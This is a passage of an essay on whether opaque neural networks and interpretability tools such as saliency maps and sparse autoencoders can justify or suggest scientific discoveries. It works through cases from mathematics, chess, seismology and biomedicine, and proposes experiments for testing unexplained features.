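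The melanoma case is less convincing than the others. Knowing that a mole's appearance indicates cancer doesn't show that a particular network uses the relevant part of the image. In 2019, Julia Winkler and colleagues tested a commercial network on moles before and after surgeons marked the surrounding skin with ink. With the marks, the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared fell from 84% to 46%. Sullivan accepts that researchers should use saliency maps to check whether a model relies on proxies like these marks. Inspecting a model is one way to reduce link uncertainty, so opacity and link uncertainty are less separate than her argument suggests.

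Sullivan also argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that a greater risk from wrongly accepting a hypothesis requires both stronger outside validation and more transparency.

Other philosophers object that her original argument works only for a weak notion of understanding, and that explaining why something happens requires understanding the model too. Researchers also disagree about what kind of scientific model a neural network resembles. Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* compares networks to highly idealised toy models like Schelling's. Jensen's *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026) treats them as phenomenological models, which describe observed regularities without deriving them from a deeper theory.

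### Suggesting a hypothesis and justifying it

The philosopher Eamon Duede argued in 2023 that a neural network's opacity matters mainly when people treat its output as a claim that needs justification, such as a diagnosis. When a network instead suggests a hypothesis that scientists justify by other means, its internal workings don't affect whether the hypothesis is true.

One of Duede's examples comes from mathematics. In 2021, Alex Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict a knot's signature, a whole number from the algebraic theory of knots, from measurements of the knot's geometry. Its accuracy was about 78%, well above chance, which suggested a relationship that nobody had proved. By measuring how strongly each input affected the prediction, they narrowed the geometry down to three numbers. Mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, and guessed a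 formula. They then found knots that violated it and proved a corrected version:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c × vol(K) ÷ inj(K)³

Here σ(K) is the signature of the knot K, c is a constant, and vol(K) and inj(K) are two measures of the space around the knot. The proof doesn't use the network, so it would be valid even if the network's other predictions were wrong.

Duede's other example is weaker. In 2018, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network to predict the locations of aftershocks. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the standard theory, and three measures of stress in the rock explained nearly all the variation in its predictions. Duede presents this as an improvement to the theory. But in 2019, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo also reached 0.85 with a two-parameter formula using only the distance from the fault and how far the fault had slipped. The stress measures may have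 been stand-ins for distance. Duede can still argue that a hypothesis needs its own justification, but an accurate opaque model can evidently lead researchers to the wrong variables.

### Proof checkers and experiments

The recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, fits Duede's account well. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026 (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it by computer (*Alpöge/Claude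 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). None of these checks depended on knowing how Claude represents prime numbers. The justification rests on the checking program and on whether the formal statement means the same as Riemann's.

An experiment can check an empirical prediction, but it provides a weaker guarantee than a proof, which covers every case. An experiment covers only the samples and conditions tested, and its result can be wrong. Suppose a model suggests 100 hypotheses, of which five are true, and an experiment confirms true hypotheses 80% of the time and false ones 5% of the time. On average, it will confirm four true hypotheses and 4.75 false ones, so a confirmed hypothesis is more likely false than true. Repeating the experiment independently on the confirmed hypotheses leaves an average of 3.2 true and about 0.24 false, so about 93% of those remaining are true.

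Some experiments are too slow, costly or dangerous to run even once. Engineers wouldn't start a runaway reaction in a full-size chemical plant to test a prediction, but they can test a few grams in the laboratory. They then need known physics to predict from the small test how the plant will behave, because doubling every dimension of a vessel gives eight times the volume that produces heat but only four times the surface that loses it. For a disease that takes decades to develop, researchers can measure an early marker instead, but they need evidence that the marker leads to the disease. Without that evidence, a treatment can improve the marker and still harm patients, as the drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats and increased deaths did.

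When direct tests are unavailable, researchers therefore have to rely more on known science for justification. But an error in that science, like the caloric theory of heat, would also be hardest to notice without such tests.

### Calibrating on what is known

A middle course is to check an interpretability method against known variables without forcing the model to use them. If the method reliably finds variables that scientists already recognise, they have more reason to study any unfamiliar ones it finds.

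Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, did the calibration step with DINOv3. They trained a sparse autoencoder without labels and checked whether its features matched the labelled categories in a collection of everyday scenes. At least one feature reached their threshold for a match in 26% of the categories, compared with 8% for principal components and 41% for a different type of autoencoder. Even the best method missed more than half of the categories, so failing to find a feature for a concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

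They then looked for features that distinguish subspecies of *Heliconius* butterflies that mimic one another. Let P be the probability that a feature is more active on a random image of one subspecies than on a random image of the other. They ranked features by

selectivity = 2 × |P − 0.5|

which is 0 for a feature that doesn't distinguish them and 1 for one that separates them perfectly. The highest-ranked features consistently included wing markings that experts already use. Beattie and colleagues supplied only the names of the subspecies, so the method could in principle have ranked an unknown marking just as highly. They leave that search to future work. *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* goes a little further with microscope images of cells. Its method recovered known cell types and genetic changes, and also revealed subtle changes in cell shape.

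A method that calibrates well on familiar variables may still miss unfamiliar ones that the model represents differently. Researchers also have to recognise what the method finds. AMIR Lab, a Georgia Tech group that traces computations in protein models, acknowledges that current biological knowledge limits its ability to interpret features.

### New chess concepts

Chess offers the most complete example of the middle course. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that the system nevertheless represents many concepts that human players use. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) then looked for concepts that human players don't have.

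Researchers compared AlphaZero's internal activations, z, along the line of play it chose with those along worse lines it had considered. For each position, they searched for a vector v, with few non-zero entries, for which v·z was higher along the chosen line than along the worse ones. They treated each such vector as a candidate concept.

The researchers tested whether each concept was useful by teaching it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the relevant moves. The earlier version trained on some positions that illustrated the concept and was then tested on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Another step removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's representations of human games could account for them about as well as its representations of its own games.

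Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square the grandmaster would have chosen in the first place. The pawn move weakens Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later and come out ahead.

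The grandmasters together found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Because scores changed by whole puzzles, with eight gains and two losses, the standard error across concepts should be at least 0.3. The evidence for learning is therefore weaker than they suggest.

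No comparison group studied ordinary AlphaZero positions. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may only have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and find it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. Still, the grandmasters seem to have learned something from AlphaZero's internal variables that no one had yet named.

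### Fragment lengths and Alzheimer's disease

Natural science seems to have no equally complete case, in which researchers read a previously unknown finding from a model's internal variables and then confirmed it by experiment. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, comes closest. Goodfire studied Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model of DNA and the chemical tags on it. A classifier built on Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments that cells release into the blood.

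Goodfire expected the classifier to rely mainly on the chemical tags, which earlier research had linked to the disease. But nine sparse autoencoder features accounted for most of its performance, and all nine closely followed the length of the fragments. Goodfire then left Pleiades aside and fitted a simple statistical model to fragment lengths in blood samples from 81 people. It tested this model on 25 people from another study:

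| Information used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment lengths | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Chemical tags | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types the fragments came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The combined model did no better than chance on Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), so it probably doesn't detect brain disease in general. But the intervals overlap widely, and 25 people are too few to establish that fragment lengths work better than chemical tags. Fragment lengths can also depend on how a laboratory handles blood. Goodfire acknowledges that the signal may reflect data collection rather than the disease, and that only experiments can establish a biological mechanism.

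Alignment with known quantities helped here. Biologists already measured fragment length and used it in research on detecting cancer, but its possible connection to Alzheimer's disease was new. Without a known quantity to compare them with, the nine features would have remained unnamed directions. Many discoveries are probably new relationships between familiar variables, and the objection from discovery is weaker for these than for a case like caloric.

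Scientists have made discoveries with learned models and confirmed them by experiment, but they did so by explaining the models' outputs in terms of their inputs. In 2023, Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues used networks to score about 12 million compounds as possible antibiotics, then searched for the parts of the molecules responsible for high scores. This did not require knowing what the networks' internal variables represented. They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found a new structural class that works against drug-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*, including in infected mice.

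### Features that match nothing

A feature that matches no known quantity may represent something new to science. It may also represent something known but missing from the catalogue, mix several known things, or be an artefact of the autoencoder or of data collection. For example, the letters on the edges of chest X-rays would produce a feature that predicts the diagnosis well but matches nothing in a medical catalogue.

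Inventing a plausible name for such a feature is easy. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a language model's description of a feature can sound coherent but be false. For example, it may refer to a pattern at one end of a protein when the feature is also active at the other.

Features with established names need checking too. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, linked one of its features to prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA* (2026) tested this feature on other genomes. The feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active outside the prophages. A detector based on the feature had an average correlation of 0.636 with the correct labels, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's representation. Activity outside the labelled regions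 could in principle come from uncatalogued prophages, but noise is an equally good explanation until someone examines those regions.

Coordinates may also seem to combine unrelated things because of poor tools. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that flaws in the architecture and weak interpretability methods were the main causes in an early image network. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, almost all the coordinates in the last layer became easy to interpret. The argument is a working hypothesis based on image and language models, and it may not hold for models of weather or cells.

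The four explanations predict different results, so researchers can test them, starting with the cheapest:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact | Retrain the autoencoder, apply it to an untrained network, and use data from another laboratory | The feature disappears in new runs or data, or also appears in the untrained network |
| Mixture | Predict the feature's strength from several known quantities together | They account for nearly all of it |
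| Incomplete catalogue | Ask experts to examine the strongest examples without seeing the feature's proposed name | They recognise a known phenomenon |
| New science | Run an experiment where the feature and current knowledge predict different results | The feature's prediction is correct |

None of the first three tests is decisive. A real variable may disappear in a new run because the autoencoder divides it differently, and experts can mistake something new for something familiar. The experiment is the most important test because its result depends on the real system, not the dictionary.

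Suppose a feature in a protein model is active at positions that no database lists as important for binding. Researchers could choose ten mutations that the feature suggests will disrupt binding and ten similar mutations elsewhere in the same protein, selecting all 20 so that existing methods predict little effect. They would record their predictions, then have a laboratory measure binding without being told which group each mutation belongs to. If eight of the first ten disrupt binding and only two of the others do, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in the predicted direction about 1% of the time. That would be good evidence that the feature tracks something existing methods miss, though finding out what would take further experiments.
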